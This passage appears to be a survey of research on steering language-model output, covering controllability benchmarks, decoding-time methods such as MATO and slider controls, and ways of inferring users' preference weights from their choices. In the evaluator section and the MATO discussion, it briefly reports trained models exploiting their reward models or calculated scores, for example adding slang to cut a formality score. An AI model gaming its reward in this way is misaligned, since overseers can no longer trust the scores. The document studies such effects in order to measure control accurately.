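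A model may be able to produce every level of an attribute and still produce the wrong one when asked for a specific level. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tests these two abilities separately. A level is reachable from a given start of a conversation if some request produces it. The model is controllable over a range if, from nearly every start, every level in that range is reachable. Calibration describes how well the level produced matches the request.

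Nobody can try every request, so Cheng and colleagues calculate how many a tester needs to sample. With $N$ levels, the number $m$ has to satisfy

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

With at least $1-\delta$ confidence, a large enough sample of requests includes every level that a random request produces with probability $p$ or more. For ten levels and $\delta=p=0.05$, 104 requests are enough. The tester repeats this for many conversation starts and keeps the levels that the model reached from every start. The guarantee holds regardless of how the model works, but only for the kinds of requests and conversations in the sample.

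In one test, users asked for a story with a formality between 0 and 1, and a separate model scored the result. Without examples in the prompt, Qwen models reached more levels as they grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Calibration improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion and then leveled off. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, which is the error it would get by always writing at 0.5. Choosing a formality at random would give an error of 0.33. Because the model's output did follow the request to some extent, this comparison mainly shows that average error should be reported with the correlation between requested and scored formality.

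Adding examples to the prompt helped more than using a larger model. With five examples in the prompt and five turns of feedback, Qwen3-4B reached every level, with a median error of 0.09. Gemma3-4B also reached every level but matched requests less closely, and SmolLM3-3B missed some levels. The models often overshot after feedback, even though the feedback included both the requested score and the score they had just received. Control also depended heavily on the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for a string of a given length, but poorly calibrated on formality.

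### General and specific requests

How well a model follows a request can also depend on how specific the request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark with requests at three levels of detail. A first-level request might be to express autonomy. The second level specifies how, for example by describing choices as self-directed, and the third requires an exact feature, such as the word "self-authored". The benchmark covers personality, sentiment and language features, with eight concepts at each level.

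Xu and colleagues compared prompting with activation steering, which changes a model's internal numerical state while it writes. GPT-4.1 mini rated each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instructions and how fluent it was. The researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any of them is low. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three domains. DiffMean takes its steering direction from the average difference between examples with and without the concept, while RePS learns a direction by training.

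| Method | General aim | Manner | Exact feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

All three worked about equally well for a general aim, but only prompting kept working for an exact feature. This is compatible with Chang and colleagues' poor results for prompting, because SteerEval tests one concept at a time and doesn't measure whether the answer's length, difficulty or other attributes also changed. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a broader test for side effects that compares steered and unsteered models on language quality, general abilities, and safety and reliability.

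### Swiss-Knife: a strong front and a weak control

Karmakar and colleagues compared six decoding methods, including the unsteered model, using 120 prompts at each of seven settings. Swiss-Knife had the best balanced results, measured by the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty. Yet its steering was weak, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.212 between requested weights and resulting scores. It scored 0.649 on honesty when all the weight was on honesty, less than the 0.694 it reached at two mixed settings.

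The figure of 0.212 appears to be wrong. The published scores reproduce it only when the honesty scores are paired with the harmlessness weights and the safety scores with the honesty weights. The correct pairs give about 0.26, which is still weak. The table uses the correct pairs and adds the spans. Its last two columns list the figures in the order quality, safety and honesty.

| Method | Balanced score | Hypervolume | Spans | Rank correlations |
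|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.797 | 0.580 | 0.034, 0.018, 0.045 | 0.21, 0.67, −0.1 |
| Unsteered model | 0.750 | 0.495 | 0.049, 0.013, 0.033 | 0.45, 0.29, −0.62 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.708 | 0.506 | 0.308, 0.088, 0.203 | 0.71, 0.95, 0.15 |

The unsteered model's correlations are due to chance, so correlations across only seven settings are weak evidence of steering. Swiss-Knife's spans are also close to the unsteered model's. Rewarded soups produced worse answers on average but responded far more to the preference weights, especially on safety.

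A score that rewards a fixed balance between qualities is a poor way to judge a model when the user requests a different balance. With all the weight on harmlessness, rewarded soups got a safety score of 0.998, the highest of any method, while Swiss-Knife scored 0.973, below the unsteered model's 0.981. Karmakar and colleagues nevertheless say that rewarded soups collapsed at this setting, because its balanced score fell to 0.543.

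The design of Swiss-Knife may explain its weak steering. Fluency accounts for half of each comparison between candidate continuations, whatever the preference weights. The final choice is also quite random. Ignoring a small adjustment for uncertainty, a candidate 1.5 standard deviations above average on both scores used in that choice is less than three times as likely to win as one that is 1.5 below. A method like this can raise the front by improving answers at every setting, without making the answers differ much between settings.

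### When the evaluator is wrong

All of these checks depend on the scores being reliable. A policy that has learned the quirks of its training reward model can appear both capable and steerable when that model scores it, but not when a different one does. Lee and colleagues saw this in their tests of Rewards-in-Context.

Calculated attributes avoid a judge's biases, but a model can exploit them too. When Chang and colleagues' trained model had to make a news story less formal, it added interjections and phrases such as "totally getting roasted". This lowered the formality score by 17.3 points, as requested, but it also lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, which raised the reading level from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6. The formulas also don't always match a language model's judgment of which of two texts has more of an attribute. The two agreed 84% of the time for length, but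 only 67% for diversity of vocabulary.

Judges that reward length can make steering look better than it is. Suppose a judge adds half a point for every 100 words, and a model writes 100 words at the lowest helpfulness weight and 500 at the highest. The helpfulness span is then 2 points and the order of the settings can be perfect, even if the longer answers are no more useful. Length can also distort the trade-off, as it probably did in the UltraFeedback experiments. Researchers can check for these effects by reporting length at every setting and comparing answers of similar length.

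A judge may also give the same response different scores on different passes. Karmakar and colleagues' judge scored responses from two identical configurations in separate passes. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.984 for harmfulness but only 0.268 for helpfulness, and the helpfulness score for the same response changed by 0.167 on average. If these errors are random, they shift an average over 120 prompts by about 0.015, nearly half of Swiss-Knife's span on quality.

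### Which models the studies tested

| Study | Models tested | Release of the newest |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, o1-mini, o3-mini, Llama 3 to 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, Qwen3 | April 2025 |
| *GenCtrl*, text tests | Qwen models up to 14B, Gemma3-4B, SmolLM3-3B | 2025 |
| SteerEval | Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 |
| Swiss-Knife | Qwen2.5-7B, with a 3B model writing the candidates | 2024 |

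None of these studies tested a model from 2026, and all except Chang and colleagues' used only small models. Today's leading models are far more capable and may follow such requests much better. Chang and colleagues found that newer and larger models changed attributes by more accurate amounts but had nearly as many side effects, so current models may still have that problem. Running their published test on current models would show whether they do.

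## Stating a trade-off in numbers or in words

A user who wants to steer a model has to specify which qualities matter and how much each one matters. With most steerable policies, the developer chooses the qualities during training, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and perhaps humor, and the user can only set numerical weights on them. An experienced hunter who wants expert-level advice can't request it this way, because none of the weights controls expertise. The hunter could name both qualities in a written request for "expert advice, but fairly cautious", but the model would have to infer how much caution "fairly" means.

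The common interfaces divide these two jobs differently.

| Interface | Example | Precision | Range | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference weights | 0.8 helpfulness, 0.2 harmlessness | exact input, but the effect depends on the reward scales | trained dimensions | hard to interpret in advance |
| Target scores | verbosity 1 out of 4 | an exact level, if the model can reach it | scored dimensions | easy to read, but users can ask for the impossible |
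| Slider | "funny" at 5 out of 7 | small steps, with possibly uneven effects | fixed dimensions, or any phrase in some systems | easy to adjust after seeing an answer |
| Short instruction | "slightly shorter" | coarse | any quality the user can name | easiest for a single change |
| Full description | "Be brief, except about medication" | no fixed amounts | any quality, with conditions | takes effort to write, but users can reuse it |

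### Words for amounts

Chang and colleagues found that models often misjudge the size of a change described as "slightly" or "much". *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tests for the same weakness using numbers instead of text rewriting. Each request told a model to increase a task's allocation, using one of ten intensity words, and the model had to respond with a number. The numbers roughly followed the order of the words' intensity, but several words received the same number, so a user who switched between two of those words would see no change.

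Words work better if the system first measures how a model responds to them. *ColorRef* (2026) had two models revise colors according to short verbal corrections. It measured how far each phrase moved a model's colors and used the results to choose phrases for new colors. This reduced the error for both models, mainly by avoiding corrections that were too large. Corrections given as exact numbers brought the colors close to the target, though they also gave the models more information than a phrase can.

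### MATO: qualities in words, priorities in numbers

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, let users describe any qualities in plain language and give each one a preference weight. Their method needs no training and no separate reward model, because it derives the rewards from the language model itself. For a quality with the instruction $c_k$, such as "use concise language", the reward for the next token is

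$$\hat r_k(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},c_k)}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the instruction raises a token's probability from 10% to 20%, the reward is $\beta\log 2$. A token that becomes less likely gets a negative reward.

MATO then combines the model's probabilities under the separate instructions, using the rule that Multi-Objective Decoding applies to several trained models. It also multiplies in the probabilities from a single prompt containing all the instructions and weights, which helps keep the text coherent. Finally, it amplifies the difference between the result and the uninstructed model's probabilities.

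The preference weights change during the answer. If $\hat R_k$ is the total reward for a quality so far, its new weight is

$$w_k^* \propto w_k\,e^{-\hat R_k/\tau},$$

so a neglected quality gains weight. This makes sense when the user wants an even balance, but it can work against an uneven one. Suppose a user asks for 0.8 on expertise and 0.2 on accessibility, and expertise is ahead by one point of total reward. With $\tau = 1$, the value in the main experiments, the weights become about 0.6 and 0.4. At a lead of 1.39 they are equal, although this user presumably wanted expertise to be ahead. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that their derivation doesn't show that the rewards for different qualities share a scale.

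Their first experiment tested how well answers met written preferences. Each of the 945 requests came with four equally weighted preferences, and GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference. Qwen3-8B averaged 3.66 without seeing the preferences, 4.19 with them in the prompt, and 4.30 with MATO. Putting the preferences in the prompt therefore gave more than 80% of the total gain. MATO helped somewhat more with each answer's lowest-scoring preference, raising that score from 3.23 to 3.42.

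Prompting is also hard to beat for a single quality. *CLIPer* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier to estimate how well each possible next token fits six named preferences, such as "concise" or "playful". A number sets how strongly the classifier influences the main model. The steered model won only 53% of comparisons with a model that had the preference in its prompt. Su and colleagues chose the strength setting according to how often the answers beat prompting, so they did not test it as a control for users.

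The second MATO experiment tested steering between helpfulness and humor at six settings. Results from multi-objective RLHF, Rewards-in-Context and Multi-Objective Decoding were spread smoothly along the front but generally scored lower than those from methods without training. Prompting scored well, but its results were poorly spread even though the prompt contained the numeric weights. MATO had the best front among the methods without training. Luo and colleagues present these results in a plot without summary numbers, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

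The trained methods' low scores are odd, because these methods were trained on the same reward models that scored the test. Luo and colleagues suggest that the test prompts differed from the training data. They also found that trained models sometimes exploited the reward models instead of giving useful answers, but this would normally raise scores, so it can't explain the low ones.

Training can improve the poor spread that prompting gives. MAESTRO, which trains a model to follow a percentage prefix, steered well, and the steering partly transferred to a pair of qualities the model hadn't been trained on. MATO avoids that training but takes about 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for a single trained model.

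### From Words to Widgets: a slider for any phrase

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, turn phrases in a user's own prompt into controls. Suppose the prompt asks for a funny blog post in three paragraphs comparing the price of two phones, with a table. GPT-5.3 finds the adjustable phrases, and the system gives each one a suitable control:

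- a slider for "funny"
- a stepper for the number of paragraphs
- a dropdown for "price", with alternatives such as "camera" or "battery"
- a toggle for the table

Steppers and dropdowns only change the words in the prompt. Sliders and toggles use the same log-ratio as MATO. The system takes the ratio of each token's probability with the phrase to its probability without it, then multiplies the log of that ratio by a strength $\lambda$. If "funny" doubles a token's probability, a strength of 3 multiplies it by eight before rescaling, and a strength of 0 removes the effect. The strengths don't have to sum to one, so a user can make an answer both funnier and more formal without lowering any other strength.

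Zhang and colleagues requested seven intensity levels for 30 combinations of attributes, and GPT-5-mini rated the intensity of the answers from 1 to 7. With perfect control, the rating would rise by one point per level. It rose by 0.61 with their method and by 0.32 with prompts such as "formality: 2/7". A second analysis with another judge gave 0.58 and 0.31. Control was weaker when several attributes were active, and a few attributes responded better to numeric prompts, including "friendly" (0.34, against 0.10 with their method).

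These figures come from a much wider range of strengths than the slider that users received. The test spread its seven levels from −10 to 10, 3.33 apart, while the finished slider runs from 0 to 3, less than one step of the test. Zhang and colleagues chose the narrower range because the effect leveled off above 3 and negative strengths were hard to interpret. The test therefore shows that the method can change an attribute more than a numeric prompt can, but not whether the slider's seven positions are evenly spaced.

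Twelve people then tried to reproduce target texts, such as an apologetic email to a client, by prompting alone. They used both the controls and an ordinary chat interface with the same underlying model. Each text had four target preferences, of which people met an average of 3.61 with the controls and 3.31 with chat. They rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with the controls and 4.08 with chat. One participant complained about asking a chat model to shorten a text: "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%."

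The prototype also suggested preferences, highlighted the words that each control had affected and kept a version history, so the study can't show how much the sliders contributed. The suggestions may have mattered a good deal, since all twelve participants valued them and several hadn't known which qualities they wanted to change. Users can therefore have trouble naming the qualities, which a better control for amounts wouldn't solve.

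Eleven of the twelve participants preferred the controls for writing where style matters, but eight preferred plain prompting for simple tasks. One participant could not interpret a slider's middle positions until they had tried its maximum.

### ParetoChat: translating requests into settings

Another approach lets the user state preferences in words throughout and has a language model choose the numbers. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes such a system for optimization problems at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. It shows how the translation from words to numbers can go wrong, though the system did not involve the style of a model's answers.

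In one example, the user has to balance cost against delivery time, and the system translates each request into settings for an ordinary optimization program. It turns a request to balance both equally into weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and a request for a delivery time "somewhere around 30 minutes" into a target level. When the user asks for something between two earlier solutions, the system sets upper and lower limits on both objectives. The program then finds a solution, and the system explains which settings it used.

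Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with a language model as the user. This simulated user made requests to find a solution that scored well on a hidden formula. ParetoChat needed five to seven solutions on average, while two established methods needed about nine to 25. Its final choices were competitive in some tests but less consistent than those of the other methods. When the formula was non-linear, its choices were worse on average than those of both other methods on every type of problem.

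In a separate case with 449 delivery orders, a user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay. ParetoChat gave that objective a weight of 0.8, which produced a total delay of 288 minutes. When asked to go lower, it reused the same weights, then tried a weight of 0.9, which gave 285 minutes. It gave delivery delay strict priority, which means minimizing it before any other objective, only after the user named that method. The total delay was still 285 minutes, so the mistake had added at most three minutes.

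Giving one objective strict priority can be a worse reading of "minimize" than balancing it against others. When the same user asked to minimize pickup delay, ParetoChat did give it strict priority, which cut pickup delay to zero but raised delivery delay to 2,034 minutes. A balanced setting gave a pickup delay of 4 minutes and a delivery delay of 368. Few managers would accept 1,666 more minutes of delivery delay to avoid 4 minutes of pickup delay, though the user literally asked for that. ParetoChat displays its settings so that users can catch such errors.

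Ceyhan notes that target levels are often easier to interpret than weights. For example, a manager knows what 30 minutes means. The same is true of targets for the word count or reading grade of a language model's answers, but users can't interpret a humor target of 7 until they have seen some answers.

### From Weights to Words: showing users what the model inferred

The systems above turn a user's words into numbers. The method in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) also works in the other direction. It first finds which qualities matter in a field such as movies. It then infers numbers from a person's choices, describes these numbers in words and lets the person correct them.

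1. It selects 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons for choosing each side of every pair.
3. The model groups the reasons into themes and condenses these into 10 or 15 dimensions. Each has a name and a description of both ends, such as "Public" and "Private" for privacy.
4. The model compares pairs of options on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into scores.
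5. A regression ties each dimension to a direction in an embedding space, where a list of 4,096 numbers represents the meaning of each option.

Let $\phi(a)$ be the embedding of option $a$ and $v_k$ the direction for dimension $k$. Options $a$ and $a'$ differ on that dimension by $u_k = v_k^\top(\phi(a)-\phi(a'))$, and the predicted probability that a person chooses $a$ over $a'$ is $\sigma(\sum_k \theta_k u_k)$. The numbers $\theta_k$ describe the person's preferences. Unlike preference weights, they can be negative and don't have to sum to one.

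Suppose a comedy is 2 points higher on humor than a thriller and 1 point lower on action. For a person with $\theta$ values of 0.5 on humor and 1 on action, the weighted differences sum to zero, so the person is predicted to be equally likely to choose either film. If the $\theta$ value for humor rises to 1, the predicted probability of choosing the comedy rises to 73%.

After each choice, the system can display three inferences in words, such as "You love humor intensity". The person confirms each one, removes it, or picks another of five levels from "prefer to skip" to "love". The system averages these responses into a profile $\bar\theta$ and fits $\theta$ to the choices with an added penalty, $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$. A larger $\mu$ gives the person's statements more influence relative to their choices.

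Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments in which each participant made 20 choices, one with 450 people on moral dilemmas and one with 449 on movies. In the groups that saw no inferences, the ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices more accurately than ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for movies. They also did at least as well as the ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most, so using dimensions that people can read did not reduce accuracy.

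The other groups could edit the inferences. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with using the same dimensions and choices without the edits. The "live" columns use the settings that ran during the experiment. The "tuned" columns use better settings that the researchers chose afterward, using data from other participants.

| What people could do | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Movies, tuned | Movies, live |
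|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Choose a level | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

Editing improved prediction in three of the four tuned cases. With the live settings, only the gain of 1.8 points was statistically significant. A developer could find good settings with a small pilot study, so the tuned results are a reasonable guide to what the method can do, but each new field needs its own pilot. The edits helped most after a few choices, when the choices alone gave little information.

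People preferred the profile that included their edits in all four cases, even for movies in the confirm-or-remove group, where the edits did not improve accuracy. Users may like a profile because it matches how they see themselves or because they helped to write it, so their approval is weak evidence that a model has learned how they choose.

The method also produced 15 dimensions for language model responses, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, but Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test these with people. The dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 15% to 17% in the other fields, and they overlapped more. For example, "actionability" and "practicality" both describe advice that a reader can use. Editing a profile based on these dimensions might work less well than it did for dilemmas.

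### When to use words and when to use numbers

Words are better than numbers for naming a quality, because no developer can train a reward dimension for everything users might want. A single sentence can also make a preference depend on context, as in "Be brief, except about medication." A system with fixed preference weights would have to recognize the topic and switch settings. In a study of Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, written preferences reached a 68% win rate.

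The drawback of stating a trade-off in words is that a developer can't test every description in advance. If an answer is too long, it is hard to tell whether the model misinterpreted "brief", gave it too little priority or followed another part of the description.

Numbers make such problems easier to find. A developer can run the same prompts at eleven settings, count the reversals and repeat the test after every update. A company can record which setting produced an answer, and a user can return to one that worked. But these checks measure the output, which may not follow the number. If a model ignores the weights in its prompt, stating them as numbers gives a false impression of precision.

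For a single request, a short instruction is usually enough, and the user can correct the answer with a follow-up instruction. Numeric controls are more useful to someone who needs the same style across hundreds of answers, such as the operator of the homework service. The operator could describe each quality in words, adjust its strength by testing it on sample questions, and save the result. The saved setting should include the descriptions as well as the numbers, since changing "friendly" to "warm" could alter the answers even if the numbers stayed the same.

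## Inferring a user's preference weights from choices

To state a trade-off in numbers or words, users first have to know what it is. Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, point out that users may not have the words to describe what they value in an answer, or may not even be aware of it. A system can instead show a user pairs of answers, record each choice, and infer which preference weights would explain the choices.

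### Why people struggle to state their preference weights

How much a quality should count depends on how much the options differ on it. If every available answer has between 100 and 120 words, brevity hardly matters, but it matters a lot if some answers run to 2,000. People tend to miss this when they state weights directly. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports experiments in which these weights did not change with the range of outcomes. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports that people did adjust, but by less than the theory requires.

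Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared stated preferences with choices. They had 267 adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then make 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices from the earlier choices and 71% from the instructions. It needed only two earlier choices to predict as well as it did from the instructions. Instructions that an AI model wrote in the same setting did about as well as the choices, so the preferences could be put into words, but people had trouble doing so. The written instructions worked better than choices for a quarter of participants, but participants did no better than chance at picking the method that suited them. Lotteries differ only in amounts and probabilities, so these results may not apply to preferences about writing style.

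Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They analyzed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people said how important seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, were to them and then rated responses from 21 language models. The survey didn't ask about length, formatting or refusals, yet these were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the seven qualities. People's stated priorities did not predict how much length counted in their ratings, but length counted less for those who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations.

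### One choice, one update

The Bradley–Terry model can turn a choice into evidence about preference weights. If $\Delta_k$ is the first response's score on dimension $k$ minus the second's, the probability that the user picks the first is

$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma\Big(c\sum_k w_k \Delta_k\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in DPO and $c$ sets how consistently the user picks the response with the higher weighted sum.

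Suppose the first response is 2 points better on helpfulness and 1 point worse on brevity. The system considers two possible users, one with a helpfulness weight of 0.8 and one with a weight of 0.2, and starts with even odds. With $c = 1$:

- At 0.8, the weighted difference is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, so the user would pick the first response 80% of the time.
- At 0.2, the difference is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, and the user would pick it 40% of the time.

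Suppose the user picks the first response. That choice is twice as likely if the weight is 0.8 as it is under the other weight, so the odds in favor of 0.8 go from 1:1 to 2:1, and the probability that the weight is 0.8 rises from 50% to about 67%. If the user had picked the second response, that probability would have fallen to 25%. A real system updates the probability of every possible set of weights in the same way, instead of only two.

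The result depends on the starting probability and on $c$. If four out of five earlier users had a weight of 0.2, the system could start with a 20% probability that this user's weight is 0.8, and the same choice would raise that to only 33%. From a starting probability of 50%, one choice would raise it to 81% at $c = 3$, but only to 52% at $c = 0.1$. A developer who overestimates how consistently users choose will therefore infer their weights too confidently from careless choices.

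### Which comparisons teach the most

A good question is one where the system can't predict the answer but the user can answer easily. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, express this as the information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf w}\big[H(\text{answer}\mid \mathbf w)\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is users' own uncertainty about it, averaged over the preference weights they might have. The table applies the formula to the two possible users above.

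| Difference in helpfulness, brevity | Picks first at 0.8 | Picks first at 0.2 | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| +2, +2 | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| +2, −1 | 80% | 40% | 0.13 |
| +4, −4 | 92% | 8% | 0.59 |

A choice between two equally good responses gives no information about a user's weights, because every user would be guessing. A pair in which one response is better on both dimensions gives no information about the weights either, but it can check whether the user is paying attention. *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* describes a survey that included one such question as an attention check. In the best pairs, the user has to give up a lot of one quality to get a lot of the other.

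Bıyık and colleagues developed the formula for robots, to replace a popular rule that considered only how many possible preferences an answer would rule out. For learning how fast a robot should move, the older rule could select a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 meters per second, which nobody can tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options was among that rule's best solutions. In a later user study, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule. Information gain led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, and to faster learning. Bıyık and colleagues also suggest setting the minimum gain that would justify the user's time for each question, and stopping when no question exceeds its minimum. With a minimum of 0.2 bits, the third pair in the table would not be worth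 asking about, but the fourth would.

Pairs that differ on every dimension can also fail to distinguish users with different weights. Suppose the first response is 2 points better on both helpfulness and humor and 2 points worse on brevity. One user has weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.1 on humor and 0.2 on brevity. Another has 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The weighted difference is 1.2 for both, so they are equally likely to pick the first response, and adding more pairs like this won't tell them apart. If the responses are equally funny, the differences become 1.0 and −0.2, and the users pick the first response 73% and 45% of the time.

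Designers of health surveys use the same technique. *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* describes a survey with 14 attributes that varies at most four per question, and explains that keeping some attributes equal makes choices more consistent and stops people from ignoring attributes. However, *The Fold-in, Fold-out Design for DCE Choice Tasks* found that people gave more weight to attributes when they could differ than when they were held equal. A system that always varies humor might therefore overestimate how much people care about it. Language models also tend to change several attributes at once, so finding a pair that differs only in the intended attributes may require generating many candidates.

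Users could also choose from more than two options. Yang, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy*, show a decision-maker a curve of trade-offs between privacy and accuracy and ask for the best point on it. With simulated decision-makers, this took fewer interactions than pairwise choices. A language model could answer one question at eleven settings. A choice among eleven answers can carry up to 3.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for a pair, but few people would want to read all eleven.

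### PReF: learning the dimensions as well as the preference weights

The update needs reward dimensions that match what users care about. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn the dimensions from choices too. Their method, PReF, gives user $i$ the reward

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j} \lambda_i^{j}\,\phi^{j}(x,y),$$

where the base rewards $\phi^j$ are the same for everyone and the coefficients $\lambda_i^j$ belong to the user. The coefficients don't have to sum to one, and their overall size takes the place of $c$, since larger coefficients mean more predictable choices.

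To find the base rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the training choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. They use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find a few patterns that explain most of the table. These patterns initialize a neural network that scores new responses. Without this initialization, results varied much more between training runs.

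For a new user, PReF keeps the base rewards fixed and estimates only the coefficients. It picks the pair of responses whose predicted preference is most uncertain, given the user's answers so far. Suppose a user has made three close choices between responses that differ by 2 points on one base reward and not at all on another. With a typical setting, PReF's uncertainty score is 1 for another pair like these and 2 for a pair that differs by 2 points on the other base reward, so it selects the second pair. The rule doesn't account for how hard the user will find the question.

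Most of the tests used language models to simulate users. In one, each of 84 simulated users had two traits, such as a preference for concise answers. Personalized answers beat the initial model's answers 77% of the time after five choices, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. In a test based on PRISM, 15 selected questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. In the same test, personalized answers won 76.7% of comparisons after five choices, while answers that used instructions written by the PRISM participants won 61.9%. Using more than about six base rewards improved results only slightly.

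Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices that PReF used to learn their preferences, then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalized version of it. They chose the personalized version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging because the base rewards came entirely from simulated users. But the volunteers didn't compare their personalized answers with answers tailored to somebody else, so some of the gain may have come from changes that most people would like.

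### Representing uncertainty about a user

PReF estimates a single set of coefficients for each user, whether the user has made three choices or thirty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead represents each user as a probability distribution. Its method, variational reward factorization (VRF), has three steps.

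1. An encoder turns each of the user's choices into a normal distribution over positions in a "preference space", with a mean and a variance. VRF multiplies these distributions, so that precise ones count more. If one choice suggests position 1 with a variance of 1 and another suggests position 4 with a variance of 4, the result has a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.8.
2. Each base reward has its own distribution in the same space, learned from all users. The closer the user's distribution is to a base reward's, in both mean and spread, the more preference weight that base reward gets.
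3. VRF predicts choices more cautiously when the base rewards disagree.

For the last step, let $\mu$ be the weighted average of the score differences between two responses and $s^2$ their weighted variance. The predicted probability is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

With weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and score differences of +3 and −1, $\mu$ is 1 and $s^2$ is 4. The prediction falls from 73% to 65%.

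This is not quite the same as being unsure about the user, because someone who definitely wants an even balance gets the same cautious prediction as someone whose even weights merely reflect a lack of data. The combined variance in the first step also doesn't depend on whether the choices agree. If all the choices are equally precise, two that suggest positions 0 and 10 give the same variance as two that both suggest 5.

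VRF nevertheless predicted choices better than the alternatives. On simulated users with very diverse tastes, it picked the preferred response for 95.1% of new users' pairs, compared with 90.5% for one reward model shared by everyone and 81.1% for PReF. The test gave every method a fixed set of choices, so PReF couldn't use one of its main strengths, selecting its own questions. Once the language model has processed a new user's choices, VRF estimates the user's weights in a single pass that takes less than a millisecond.

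On PRISM, the gain for new users was much smaller, from 60.2% with the shared model to 61.6%. But VRF's stated probabilities were considerably more accurate, which helps a system decide when to ask another question. Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved predictions of held-out choices in PRISM by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average user improved them by 1.11. People differed in stable ways, especially in how they weighted length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate those differences well. The preferences of simulated users who consistently follow two assigned traits are much easier to learn, so results like PReF's 83% probably overstate what ten choices can achieve with real people.

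### What a question calls for and what a person likes

Some differences in preference weights come from the question. A request for a joke calls for humor, and a question about drug doses calls for accuracy, whoever asks. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, predict preference weights from the prompt alone. (This is not the group behind GDPO.) To create training targets, they take the response that annotators preferred, score it on every dimension, and convert the scores into weights:

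$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. A small network then learns to predict these weights from the prompt.

The targets measure what the preferred response was good at, which may not be why people preferred it. Suppose the preferred response scores 1 on helpfulness and 3 on harmlessness, and the rejected response scores −1 and 3. Only helpfulness can explain the choice, but with $\tau = 1$ the formula puts 88% of the weight on harmlessness. The weights also depend on the arbitrary zero point of each reward model's scores.

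The method still improved results with multi-objective RLHF on UltraFeedback, where switching from equal weights to predicted ones raised the win rate on the benchmark Arena-Hard from 44.2% to 63.5%. Equal weights were a weak baseline, since ordinary PPO reached 55.3%. Liu and colleagues also present a theorem meant to show that predicted weights approach the best possible result as training data grows. As printed, it gives only a lower bound on the remaining gap, which can't show that the gap becomes small.

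These benchmarks measure general quality rather than fit to an individual. Preference Orchestrator gives the hunter and the homework service the same weights because they ask the same question about animals. It could supply sensible defaults for people who haven't expressed a preference, but it can't tailor the weights to the individual user.

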